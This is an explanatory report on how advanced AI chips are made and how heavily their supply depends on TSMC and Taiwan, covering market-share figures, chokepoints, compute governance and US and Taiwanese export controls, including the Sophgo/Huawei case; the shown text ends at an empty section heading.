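# Taiwan, TSMC and the Exposure of the Advanced AI Chip Supply

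## How is an AI chip made, and what is a chokepoint?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, manufactures computer chips that other firms design. Its customers include Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and its factories produce the large majority of the processors used to train and run advanced AI systems. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, so the AI industry depends on an island whose political status is disputed and which lies about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at the nearest point.

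Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, governs itself and has an elected president and legislature, an army and a currency. The People's Republic of China has never ruled the island but claims it as Chinese territory. Beijing's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if it concludes that peaceful unification is no longer possible. The United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979 and has kept unofficial ties with Taiwan since. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of that year, Washington provides the island with defensive weapons and maintains its own capacity to resist an attack on it, but the Act does not oblige American forces to fight. US governments have mostly declined to say whether they would, a policy usually called strategic ambiguity. It is meant to discourage Beijing from attacking without encouraging Taipei to declare formal independence.

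### From design to data centre

The AI chips discussed here are accelerators, processors that perform the enormous number of simple multiplications AI models require. Nvidia, the best-known seller, owns no chip factory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) traces an Nvidia accelerator through the firms that contribute to it, and the table below follows that account.

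| Step | Leading firms | Home of the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other factory tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
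| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn | Taiwan |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |

Nvidia, which is based in Santa Clara, California, uses specialised design software to lay out a circuit of many billions of transistors. The result is a set of drawings, one for each layer of the chip. Engineers have to test and approve the software, the libraries of ready-made circuit blocks and the factory's process for use together, so a layout made for one manufacturer's process cannot simply be used on another's.

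A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc 30 centimetres across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, etch away what the pattern exposes, deposit new material and clean the surface, then repeat the cycle for the next layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that print with it, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. According to OECD figures cited by Marciniak, making a chip can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some types, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical processors, called dies.

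Manufacturers label each generation of this process, called a node, with a number of nanometres. The number no longer measures a physical feature of the chip, as it once did, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process. In 2026 the most advanced nodes in volume production, known as the leading edge, are the 3 nm and 2 nm classes.

To train a large model, a processor die must exchange data with memory very quickly, and ordinary memory on a circuit board is too far away and too slow. Manufacturers therefore stack several memory dies and place the stacks beside the processor. These stacks are called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, and SK hynix and Samsung make most of them in South Korea.

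Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks. In CoWoS, TSMC's main method, they sit side by side on a thin slab of silicon whose wiring connects them far more densely than a circuit board could. Packaging used to be the cheap last step of chipmaking, but for AI chips it now determines how fast data moves and how much power the product draws. A bad join can also ruin several expensive dies at once.

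Contract manufacturers then mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers. Most of these manufacturers are Taiwanese, but their plants are more widely spread than the fabs. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) places this part of the chain in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. Customers typically buy something larger than a chip. The *Business* section of NVIDIA's annual filing describes a liquid-cooled system that links 72 Blackwell accelerators with 36 general-purpose processors. Cloud companies install thousands of such systems, connect them and rent out the computing power.

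### Why fabrication is hard to copy

Every step in the table takes skill, but wafer fabrication combines several obstacles that money removes only slowly.

Cost is the most obvious barrier for a newcomer. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's initial commitment to its Arizona site at $65 billion, even though TSMC already knew how to do the work. A newcomer with the same budget would also need a complete line of tools. Marciniak points out that the toolmakers complement one another and cannot replace one another, so a fab with lithography machines but without the right inspection equipment produces nothing useful. The line also needs spare parts, the toolmakers' own service engineers and continual adjustment.

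The cost of a chip also depends on yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Suppose a process has 1,000 steps and a mistake at any one of them ruins the die. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the yield is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, the yield is about 90%. Two factories with the same machines would therefore have very different costs per chip, even though their success rates at each step differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

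Large dies make matters worse, and AI processors are among the largest that anyone makes. In the simplest textbook model the yield is *e*<sup>−*AD*</sup>, where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. With one defect for every ten square centimetres, a die of one square centimetre, roughly a phone processor, has a yield of 90%. A die of eight square centimetres, close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, has a yield of 45%. (Designers soften the blow by adding spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones.)

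Engineers lower the defect rate by running wafers, finding what went wrong and fixing it, thousands of times over. Much of what they learn is never written down. Klingler-Vidra stresses the importance of this knowledge, which Taiwan's engineers have built up over decades, and of the dense network of suppliers around the fabs. She notes that TSMC, short of skilled staff in Arizona, flew in thousands of workers from Taiwan to train local employees. If TSMC needed that many people to repeat its own process, an outsider with only the machines would find it much harder.

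### The foundry model

Until the late 1980s, a company that wanted to sell its own chips generally made them itself or used a competitor's spare manufacturing capacity. This changed when TSMC was founded in 1987. Over the previous decade, the Taiwanese government's Industrial Technology Research Institute, established in 1973, had licensed chipmaking technology from the American firm RCA and trained local engineers on it. To turn the research into a business, the government recruited Morris Chang, who had spent decades at Texas Instruments. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest. The Dutch electronics company Philips took a little over a quarter of the shares, and the government supplied nearly half of the starting capital.

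Chang's idea was a pure-play foundry, a factory that makes chips for others and sells none of its own. This restriction attracted customers, because a designer that uses a competitor's factory risks exposing its secrets and having its orders delayed when capacity is short. TSMC had no products of its own to favour, so Qualcomm and later Nvidia could trust it with their designs and spend their capital on engineers instead of factories. Firms that design chips without owning a fab became known as "fabless", and nearly all the important AI chip designers now work this way.

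The foundry model allowed more companies to design chips but, over time, left fewer manufacturing them. A foundry spreads the fixed cost of a new process over the orders of many designers, which a company making only its own chips cannot do. More orders also give the foundry more wafers to learn from, which improves its yields and attracts further orders. As each generation of equipment cost more than the last, firms with less volume stopped trying to keep up. AMD, for example, spun off its factories in 2009 as GlobalFoundries, which went on making many of its chips, according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In 2018 GlobalFoundries abandoned its work on a 7 nm process, and AMD took its most advanced designs to TSMC.

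Geography reinforced the effect. By the early 1990s, according to Klingler-Vidra, the Hsinchu Science Park south of Taipei held more than 140 chip firms and some 30,000 workers, and it drew Taiwanese engineers home from the United States. One consequence is that buyers can choose among AI accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon but still have no second source of supply if the same foundry makes them all.

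### What makes a step a chokepoint

A chokepoint, in the strict sense, is a step in a supply chain that has no ready substitute, so whoever controls it can deny others the product. This definition is more useful than the looser one commentators use, which covers almost any concentrated market. To qualify, a step must meet three conditions at once.

A chokepoint must have few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that concentration is informative only if we define the market as a single step that users cannot work around. "Semiconductors" is far too broad, while EUV lithography and advanced packaging are about right.

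For a supplier to be a chokepoint, substitutes must also be years away. Marciniak lists four factors that matter besides market share: the cost of switching, the time customers need to qualify a new source, the stocks they hold and the time needed to build new capacity. A sole supplier that others could replace in six months has little power. Leading-edge fabrication meets this test for the reasons above.

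Akimitsu argues that the danger lies in losing access to an input rather than paying more for it. If an input makes up a share *θ* of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by about *θ*%. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers need and that China refines almost alone, is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even doubling its price would barely change the chip's cost, but having none would stop production. Processor dies make up a much larger share of an accelerator's cost, but a buyer can likewise absorb a higher price for them and cannot build an accelerator without them.

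The remaining condition, the ability to exclude, is political as well as physical. Farrell and Newman (2019), two political scientists, coined the phrase "chokepoint effect" for a state's power to cut adversaries off from a network that runs through a few central hubs. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the underlying condition more generally as a position in a network that gives a bargaining advantage. Farrell and Newman argue that, besides such a position, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it. In international bank messaging, the United States and its allies could both collect information and shut others out. On the internet, by contrast, the United States could compel American companies to hand over information but lacked the institutions to make them disconnect another country.

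By this standard, the AI chip chain contains several chokepoints in a row, held by different companies and countries. TSMC cannot run its most advanced processes without ASML's machines, American software and Japanese chemicals, while ASML relies on its own suppliers for specialised optics and lasers. Marciniak prefers to call this "asymmetric interdependence" and warns against speaking of any country's supremacy. That seems right, because a country that holds one chokepoint is still exposed to whoever holds another.

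A government that controls a chokepoint can use it in two ways. It can deny chips to a rival and let everyone else buy freely. The United States has tried to deny chips to China by restricting sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. A government can also let anyone have chips on certain conditions, such as reporting where the chips are or accepting inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies on this second use. Its commentary suggests that monitors start with HBM production, the fabrication of processor dies and the steps that follow, because the supply chain is narrow enough there to watch.

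A chokepoint must be much stronger to impose conditions on every chip user than to deny chips to a rival. Denial aims to keep the rival behind, so it can work for a while even if the rival has poor chips of its own, but universal conditions fail if any large user can get good chips elsewhere. Denial can also make conditions harder to impose later. Marciniak observes that export restrictions take effect immediately but over time encourage stockpiling, domestic research and parallel supply chains. A rival with its own supply chain has less reason to accept anyone's conditions.

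### Compute governance

"Compute" is the computing power that AI systems use, and compute governance means steering AI development by controlling, tracking or setting conditions on the chips that provide it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard case for it. AI also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy these at almost no cost once they are public. Chips are physical objects, so a regulator can count them and their owner can deny others access to them, and the data centres that hold them in large numbers are hard to hide. The paper argues that governments could therefore find out who is building powerful systems, influence who gets the means to build them, and enforce rules by withholding or limiting compute. It treats the concentration of the supply chain as the property that strengthens all the others, because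 a regulator can feasibly watch a handful of factories. It also concedes that this concentration could change over time, and with it how far anyone can govern AI through chips.

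## How much of the world's AI compute depends on Taiwan?

The case for compute governance depends on a concentrated supply chain, and that concentration is usually expressed as a percentage. But the percentages measure different things. Some measure capacity and others revenue, some cover TSMC and others all of Taiwan, and "advanced" can mean anything from just under 10 nm down to 2 nm. Read carefully, they still support the conclusion that, outside China, almost every leading AI chip comes from TSMC and almost all of those chips pass through Taiwan, including the ones that start production in Arizona.

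### The origin of the 92%

Articles about Taiwan often state that the island makes 92% of the world's most advanced chips. The number comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers. According to one of its charts, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity in 2019 for making logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) on nodes below 10 nm, and South Korea had the remaining 8%. Varas and Varadarajan's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), a set of slides from shortly before, used the same chart and rounded the figure to about 90%.

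The 92% is a share of capacity, meaning the wafers that plants could process, regardless of who owned the plants or what they sold. It covers only fabs below 10 nm, which made up 2% of world capacity that year. Taiwan's share would have been lower if BCG had set the cut-off slightly higher. Intel called its best process at the time "10 nm", so its fabs almost certainly fell into the next class, 10 to 22 nm, where the United States had 43% of capacity. Intel later renamed an improved version of that process "Intel 7" to signal that it matched its rivals' 7 nm.

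The bigger problem is the figure's age. In 2019 "below 10 nm" meant the newest chips in the world, but in 2026 it includes 7 nm and 5 nm processes that are no longer the leading edge. BCG and the SIA have themselves replaced the number. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) puts Taiwan at 69% of capacity below 10 nm in 2022 and South Korea at 31%. It forecasts that by 2032 Taiwan's share will fall to 47% and the United States, which had none in 2022, will reach 28%.

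The 69% figure, cited with its year, is therefore the one to use for capacity by region, but it is a poor guide to AI chips. Samsung uses part of South Korea's capacity for its own phone processors, and a fab that could make AI accelerators is of little use to Nvidia unless Nvidia has designed a chip for it.

### TSMC's share in 2026

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, estimates that TSMC earned 72.5% of contract chipmaking (foundry) revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly $40.2 billion (*Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had 5.4%. TSMC's share was up from 70.4% two quarters earlier, according to TrendForce data in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

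This ranking counts car controllers together with AI accelerators and leaves out the processors Intel makes for itself. For the leading edge alone, the figure often repeated is "more than 90%", which the Indian newspaper Mint, for example, gave without a source in December 2026. It resembles the old 92%, but it refers to TSMC's output rather than Taiwan's capacity.

TSMC's accounts allow a rough check of the "more than 90%" figure. The company took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* reports that 33% of that came from 3 nm chips and 8% from 2 nm chips. Together they earned about $19 billion, or somewhat less if the percentages refer to wafer revenue alone, as they do in TSMC's annual figures. Even if Samsung's foundry had earned all of its previous quarter's revenue, $3.26 billion, from 3 nm and 2 nm chips, TSMC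 would have had roughly 85% of contract revenue at the leading edge. Some of Samsung's revenue came from other chips, so TSMC's true share must be higher, and "more than 90%" is believable for chips that one company makes for another. The figure is less certain for all leading-edge chips, because that total would include Intel's own processors.

Nearly all of this output comes from Taiwan. Mint reports that TSMC makes almost all its 2 nm chips there. *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a digest of TSMC's October investor conference by the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives the sites as Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Much the same is true of 3 nm chips. TSMC's first Arizona fab uses a 4 nm process called N4, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The company does not expect volume production at its second Arizona fab until 2027 or at its 3 nm fab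 in Japan until 2028.

TSMC's Arizona operation is also small. TSMC (2026) reported shipping the equivalent of 15.0 million 12-inch wafers in 2025. In 2020, it announced plans for an Arizona fab that would make 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, which is 1.6% of that total. Twice the planned rate would be about 3%. Arizona's share of 4 nm and 5 nm output is larger, since the total includes many wafers of older types. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, was apparently making a similar point when he said in December that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use "were made in America".

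### Packaging, memory and servers

A processor die made in Arizona still has to be packaged before it can work as an AI chip. Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that TSMC produced some of its first American-made processors for Nvidia's GB300 system in July 2026 but had to send them across the Pacific for packaging. Five months later, according to Mint, TSMC was still doing all its advanced packaging in Asia. The Arizona fab therefore gives Nvidia a second place to make dies but no second way to finish them. If ships and aircraft could not reach Taiwan, unpackaged dies would accumulate in Phoenix.

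The nearest substitutes are Intel and Amkor, an American packaging firm. TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*), but the first of Amkor's two plants there will open only in 2027 (Jacobs, *Apple is quietly assembling a US chip supply chain*). Intel already offers a rival method called EMIB, which connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges instead of one large slab. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, acknowledged in October that competitors had attractive offers under some cost conditions, but he maintained that CoWoS was still customers' first choice, which he has an obvious interest in saying. A customer cannot quickly move a finished design from CoWoS to EMIB, because the switch requires a different layout and a new round of testing.

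Varadarajan and colleagues estimate that Taiwan and mainland China together have nearly 60% of the world's capacity for assembling, testing and packaging chips. That includes ordinary packaging of chips for phones and cars, in which many firms compete, so the figure is of little use for judging AI chip supply, though it is sometimes cited for that purpose.

Memory is the one major component for which Taiwan is not the main source. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. By the same estimates, South Korea had 52% of world DRAM capacity in 2022 and Taiwan had about a fifth. Micron, the third HBM supplier after SK hynix and Samsung, is American but makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan. These shares don't include the base die, which sits under each HBM stack and controls the data moving in and out. In the newest generation, this die needs an advanced logic process.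 Samsung makes its own base dies, but SK hynix, the largest HBM supplier, has turned to TSMC for them.

Server assembly depends less on Taiwan because the Taiwanese firms that lead it already have plants elsewhere. Moving more assembly abroad is expensive and slow, but it does not require EUV machines or years of lowering defect rates.

| Step | Share held by Taiwan or TSMC | Year | Nearest substitute |
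|---|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, all nodes | TSMC: 72.5% of revenue | 2026, second quarter | Samsung (5.9%), SMIC (5.4%) |
| Logic capacity below 10 nm | Taiwan: 69% | 2022 | South Korea (31%) |
| Leading-edge chips, 3 nm and 2 nm | TSMC: probably over 90% of contract work, nearly all of it in Taiwan | 2026 | Samsung, Intel |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC: all its own lines are in Asia | 2026 | Intel's EMIB now, Amkor in Arizona from 2027 |
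| DRAM, the memory used in HBM | Taiwan: about a fifth of capacity | 2022 | South Korea, already the largest producer |
| Server assembly | Taiwanese firms lead, with plants in several countries | 2026 | Plants in Mexico and the United States |

### Where each AI chip comes from

TSMC makes Nvidia's main accelerators. The Blackwell generation uses a 4 nm-class process, which is why Arizona can produce some of the dies. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a 3 nm process that TSMC so far runs in volume only in Taiwan. For a while, Nvidia's newest chips will therefore depend on Taiwan more than the previous ones did, even as American production grows. Nvidia also has to share the Arizona fab with Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and with AMD, whose head, Lisa Su, said in December that the company had shipped "millions" of its top server processors from there.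 Those are general-purpose processors. AMD's AI accelerators come from TSMC's more advanced lines in Taiwan.

Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, partly to rely less on Nvidia. Both companies use TSMC to make these chips, although design partners such as Broadcom place some of the orders. Zavier Wong, a market analyst at the broker eToro, said of TSMC in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories."

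Huawei is the only major designer of AI chips whose current production would not stop if TSMC's did. American export rules have barred TSMC from supplying it since 2020, and SMIC now makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators in mainland China on a 7 nm-class process, without EUV machines. The Ascend line is not wholly separate from Taiwan, however. Analysts who opened earlier Ascend chips found TSMC dies inside, which an intermediary had apparently ordered.

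Trade statistics measure this dependence poorly. The United States imported about $116 billion of goods from Taiwan in 2024, roughly a third more than in 2023, and servers and their parts account for much of the increase. The total grew even faster in 2025. But most AI chips enter the United States inside servers, which customs officers record as computers, and a server assembled in Mexico counts as a Mexican import even if every accelerator in it came from Hsinchu. The figure for imports from Taiwan therefore understates dependence on Taiwan's fabs. It also includes goods such as bicycles and machine tools, so it overstates AI trade.

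### How close are Samsung and Intel?

In 2023, the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* reported that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make chips below 10 nm at commercial scale. SMIC has since joined them at 7 nm, but those three are still the only companies making leading-edge chips.

Intel and Samsung are already ahead of TSMC by one measure, how early their 2 nm-class chips reached the market. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both companies brought such chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, Intel with Panther Lake, a laptop processor, and Samsung with the Exynos 2600, a phone processor. TechInsights did not expect a product with a TSMC 2 nm chip until the third quarter. TSMC had begun volume production at the end of 2025, but its customers needed time to build their products.

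Volume matters more than being first, and TSMC leads widely in volume. In the third quarter of 2026, only its second with any revenue from 2 nm, TSMC earned 8% of its sales from that node. That is up to $3.7 billion, about as much as Samsung's foundry earned from all its customers at all its nodes in the previous quarter. Panther Lake and the Exynos 2600 are also chips that their makers designed for themselves. They show that Intel and Samsung each have a working process, but not that either can make another company's design, with a die several times larger, at a tolerable yield.

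Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell from 12.4% at the start of 2023 to 5.9% in mid-2026, when SMIC was only half a percentage point behind, according to UDN's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026). Part of the drop came from TSMC growing so quickly that slow-growing foundries lost share. But Samsung's foundry revenue was also lower than in mid-2024, despite the largest chip boom on record. There are some signs of recovery. TrendForce reports new orders for advanced processes and higher prices at 5 nm and below, and in 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from Samsung's new fab in Texas.

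Intel has the advantage of fabs in the United States, but it has used its newest process mainly for its own products. It may find outside customers sooner for packaging, because TSMC is short of packaging capacity and a designer could, in principle, buy dies from TSMC and have Intel package them. That would ease the packaging shortage, but the dies would still come mostly from Taiwan.

### The shortage of 2026

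Dependence on Taiwan matters more because other fabs have little spare capacity for the processes that AI chips need. TrendForce found that customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity at 5/4 nm and 3 nm in the second quarter of 2026, and TechInsights described a shortage across the leading edge. Wei told investors in October that the gap between supply and demand for AI chips was still large, according to UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, he joked to customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you," and Su asked him for more a few minutes later.

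Most of the near-term relief from the shortage will also come from Taiwan. TSMC shipped 4.48 million wafers in the third quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), about 19% more than its quarterly average for 2025. The same article counts 20 new fabs under construction, 13 of them in Taiwan, and mentions plans to convert 5 nm lines to 3 nm. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027 and is keeping its 2026 capital budget at $60–64 billion.

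In a market this tight, even a short interruption has large effects. BCG and SIA report that an earthquake in September 1999 cut power to the Hsinchu Science Park for six days and memory prices tripled, even though memory was made in several countries at the time. Buyers of AI processors would have fewer alternatives if they lost TSMC's Taiwanese output, because the Arizona fab would be full and Samsung has far too few advanced lines.

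The 2021 study also estimated that if Taiwan's foundries were permanently lost, building enough capacity elsewhere to replace them would take at least three years and $350 billion. Like the 92% figure, that estimate is dated and needs caution. At the time, all of Taiwan's foundries together earned $42 billion a year, and TSMC alone now earns more than that in a quarter.

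## Who decides today where Taiwan's chips go?

Replacing Taiwan's fabs would take years, so whoever directs their output has a large say in who can build advanced AI. Most plans to govern AI through chips assume "allied control", meaning that the advanced fabs and the tools they need are in states that will apply common rules with the United States. That assumption holds fairly well at the end of 2026, but it depends on cooperation among one company and at least four governments. Each of them can keep chips from some buyers, and none can maintain the supply without the others.

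### Who can stop a shipment

| Holder | What it can do alone | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Refuse orders, divide scarce wafers among customers, investigate buyers | American and Taiwanese law; customers who lie |
| Taipei | Require permits for certain goods and buyers, stop shipments at customs | Need for American protection; fear of harming TSMC's reputation |
| Washington | Restrict chips that foreign fabs make with American technology, impose tariffs, offer or withhold protection | Reliance on TSMC to check its customers; American designers' need for the chips |
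| The Hague and Tokyo | Refuse licences for tools and materials | Lost sales for their own companies; machines already in the fabs |

TSMC's power is the most ordinary of these and, in a shortage, probably matters most from week to week. The company decides how many wafers Nvidia, Apple and AMD each get, and no government has to approve the split. It can also dictate terms. In October 2026, Elon Musk said his companies would build and operate all of Terafab, a huge chip plant he is planning, themselves. A week later, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*, TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts that the two sides were still talking but that "the fab has got to be run by TSMC". A foundry with strong competitors would find it harder to insist on that.

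Washington's main instrument is the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US Commerce Department require a licence for a chip made and sold abroad if the fab used American software or equipment to make it and the buyer or type of chip is restricted. Every leading-edge fab uses such equipment, so the rule covers TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The department can fine violators up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*. But American officials depend largely on TSMC to find out who is really behind an order.

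The United States also has leverage outside export law. Taiwan relies on American weapons and hopes for American help in a war, and Washington can impose tariffs on Taiwanese goods. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has said a broad tariff on semiconductors is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

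The Netherlands and Japan control exports of equipment and materials that the fabs need. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Either could in principle restrict exports to Taiwan as well. Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) considers a Dutch restriction on Taiwan unlikely, and it would also take effect slowly, because TSMC would keep the machines it already has. A halt in Japanese chemical exports would disrupt production sooner, since fabs use up the chemicals every day.

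Beijing also has some control over the inputs, so allies don't hold every chokepoint in the chain. Besides gallium, Chinese companies supply almost all the world's germanium, another metal that chipmakers use. According to the same essay, Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024.

### The Sophgo dies

In 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI accelerator at the time, and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since the American ban took effect in September 2020. Two unnamed people cited by Reuters said the die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer (relayed in Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*).

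A foundry receives a layout and the customer's description of the product and its buyers, and at the time a customer could misstate either the product or its buyers. Huawei was under restrictions but Sophgo was not, so an order in Sophgo's name seems not to have drawn the same scrutiny. TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million of the dies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, calls Sophgo a "front company" for Huawei and says the deliveries took place in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo denies any link to the affair and says it gave TSMC evidence of this. Huawei denied ever having brought the 910B to market, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

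In October 2024, TSMC told the Commerce Department about a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's (DIGITIMES, *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*). It also stopped shipments to Sophgo. In November the department ordered TSMC to stop delivering AI-capable chips at 7 nm or below to China, and in January 2025 Washington blacklisted Sophgo.

TSMC appears not to have been penalized, though a fine looked likely for a while. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) compared the possible amount with the $300 million that the American hard disk maker Seagate paid in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei. The reported sum gives a rough idea of the size of the trade. If the legal maximum is twice the value of the transactions, a fine of $1 billion implies sales of at least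 $500 million, or about $170 per die. That was well under 1% of TSMC's revenue over those two years, which may help explain why nobody looked at the order more closely.

The more lasting consequence was a change in the burden of proof. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued its Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which required foundries and packaging firms to presume that any processor made at 16/14 nm or below was a restricted AI chip unless it qualified for an exemption. A customer could no longer get past the controls just by describing its chip as harmless. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a broader Biden-era regulation, the AI diffusion rule, which put the foundry requirements in doubt. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes an August 2026 letter in which Moolenaar complained that it was unclear whether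 a foundry could still send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. He also wrote that foundries had generally followed the rule anyway.

Washington tightened the rule on 19 November 2026. Under the new text, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), a designer headquartered in China can no longer rebut the presumption unless the Commerce Department has approved or authorised it. Moving the design office to Singapore does not help, because the ultimate parent company's location also counts. According to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC has since begun halting the affected Chinese orders unless the customer has an American licence, and it checks customers' owners and shipping routes. Most Chinese designers would be left with 28 nm and 40 nm processes,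 without HBM or advanced packaging.

The stricter rule also affects customers who have done nothing wrong. A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule covers chips for phones and self-driving cars and would delay shipments to developers around the world. TSMC has reportedly paused some orders from non-Chinese designers, though it has not confirmed this.

In the Sophgo case, the best available test of the controls, the system was much better at stopping a known buyer than at recognising a disguised one. Washington had the legal authority it needed in 2023, and TSMC had strong reasons to comply, yet a private laboratory found the dies only after Huawei had built them into a product. TSMC and the Commerce Department then cut off the supply within weeks of the discovery becoming public.

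### Taipei's own export law

Taiwan controls exports under its Foreign Trade Act. The government keeps one list of sensitive goods, called strategic high-tech commodities, and another of foreign companies and people who may receive them only with a permit. It also restricts technology, for example through the N-2 rule, which keeps TSMC's overseas fabs two generations behind its best process at home.

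Taipei added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers on 10 June 2025 (Nusca, *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech*, 2025). They were among 601 new names, including entities from Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Myanmar, that brought the total to 10,844 (WorldECR, *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list*, 2025). TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei under American rules almost five years earlier, so the change probably mattered less to TSMC than to the many smaller Taiwanese firms that sell parts, materials and services to Chinese fabs. An official notice of June 2026, CNA's *國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體*, announced 265 additions and 13 removals, for a total of more than 11,480. Customs officers will not release a shipment to anyone on the list without a permit.

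Taipei takes most of these names from the United Nations Security Council and friendly governments, but it does not copy the American list in full. A Taiwanese researcher argued in August 2026 that the government should review companies Washington listed before 2022 to close gaps in Taiwan's own controls, but should not automatically adopt every American designation (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026)).

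A list of buyers also stops only the buyers named on it, a weakness that Sophgo exposed. The larger gap is in the list of goods. As of October 2026, sending AI chips to China without authorisation was not in itself a crime in Taiwan. Officials could warn sellers that they might be breaking American rules, but prosecutors had to find another Taiwanese law that the smuggler had broken. Kung Ming-hsin, the economics minister, said that month that the government would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to the controlled goods, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*).

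Kung gave no starting date, but explained that Taiwan had made "quite some commitments" in its 2026 trade agreement with the United States. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reports that Kung's ministry plans to align local regulations with the US foreign direct product rule. Until it does, the ban that keeps Taiwan's best AI chips out of China is largely an American one, which TSMC carries out in Taiwan.

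### The South African test

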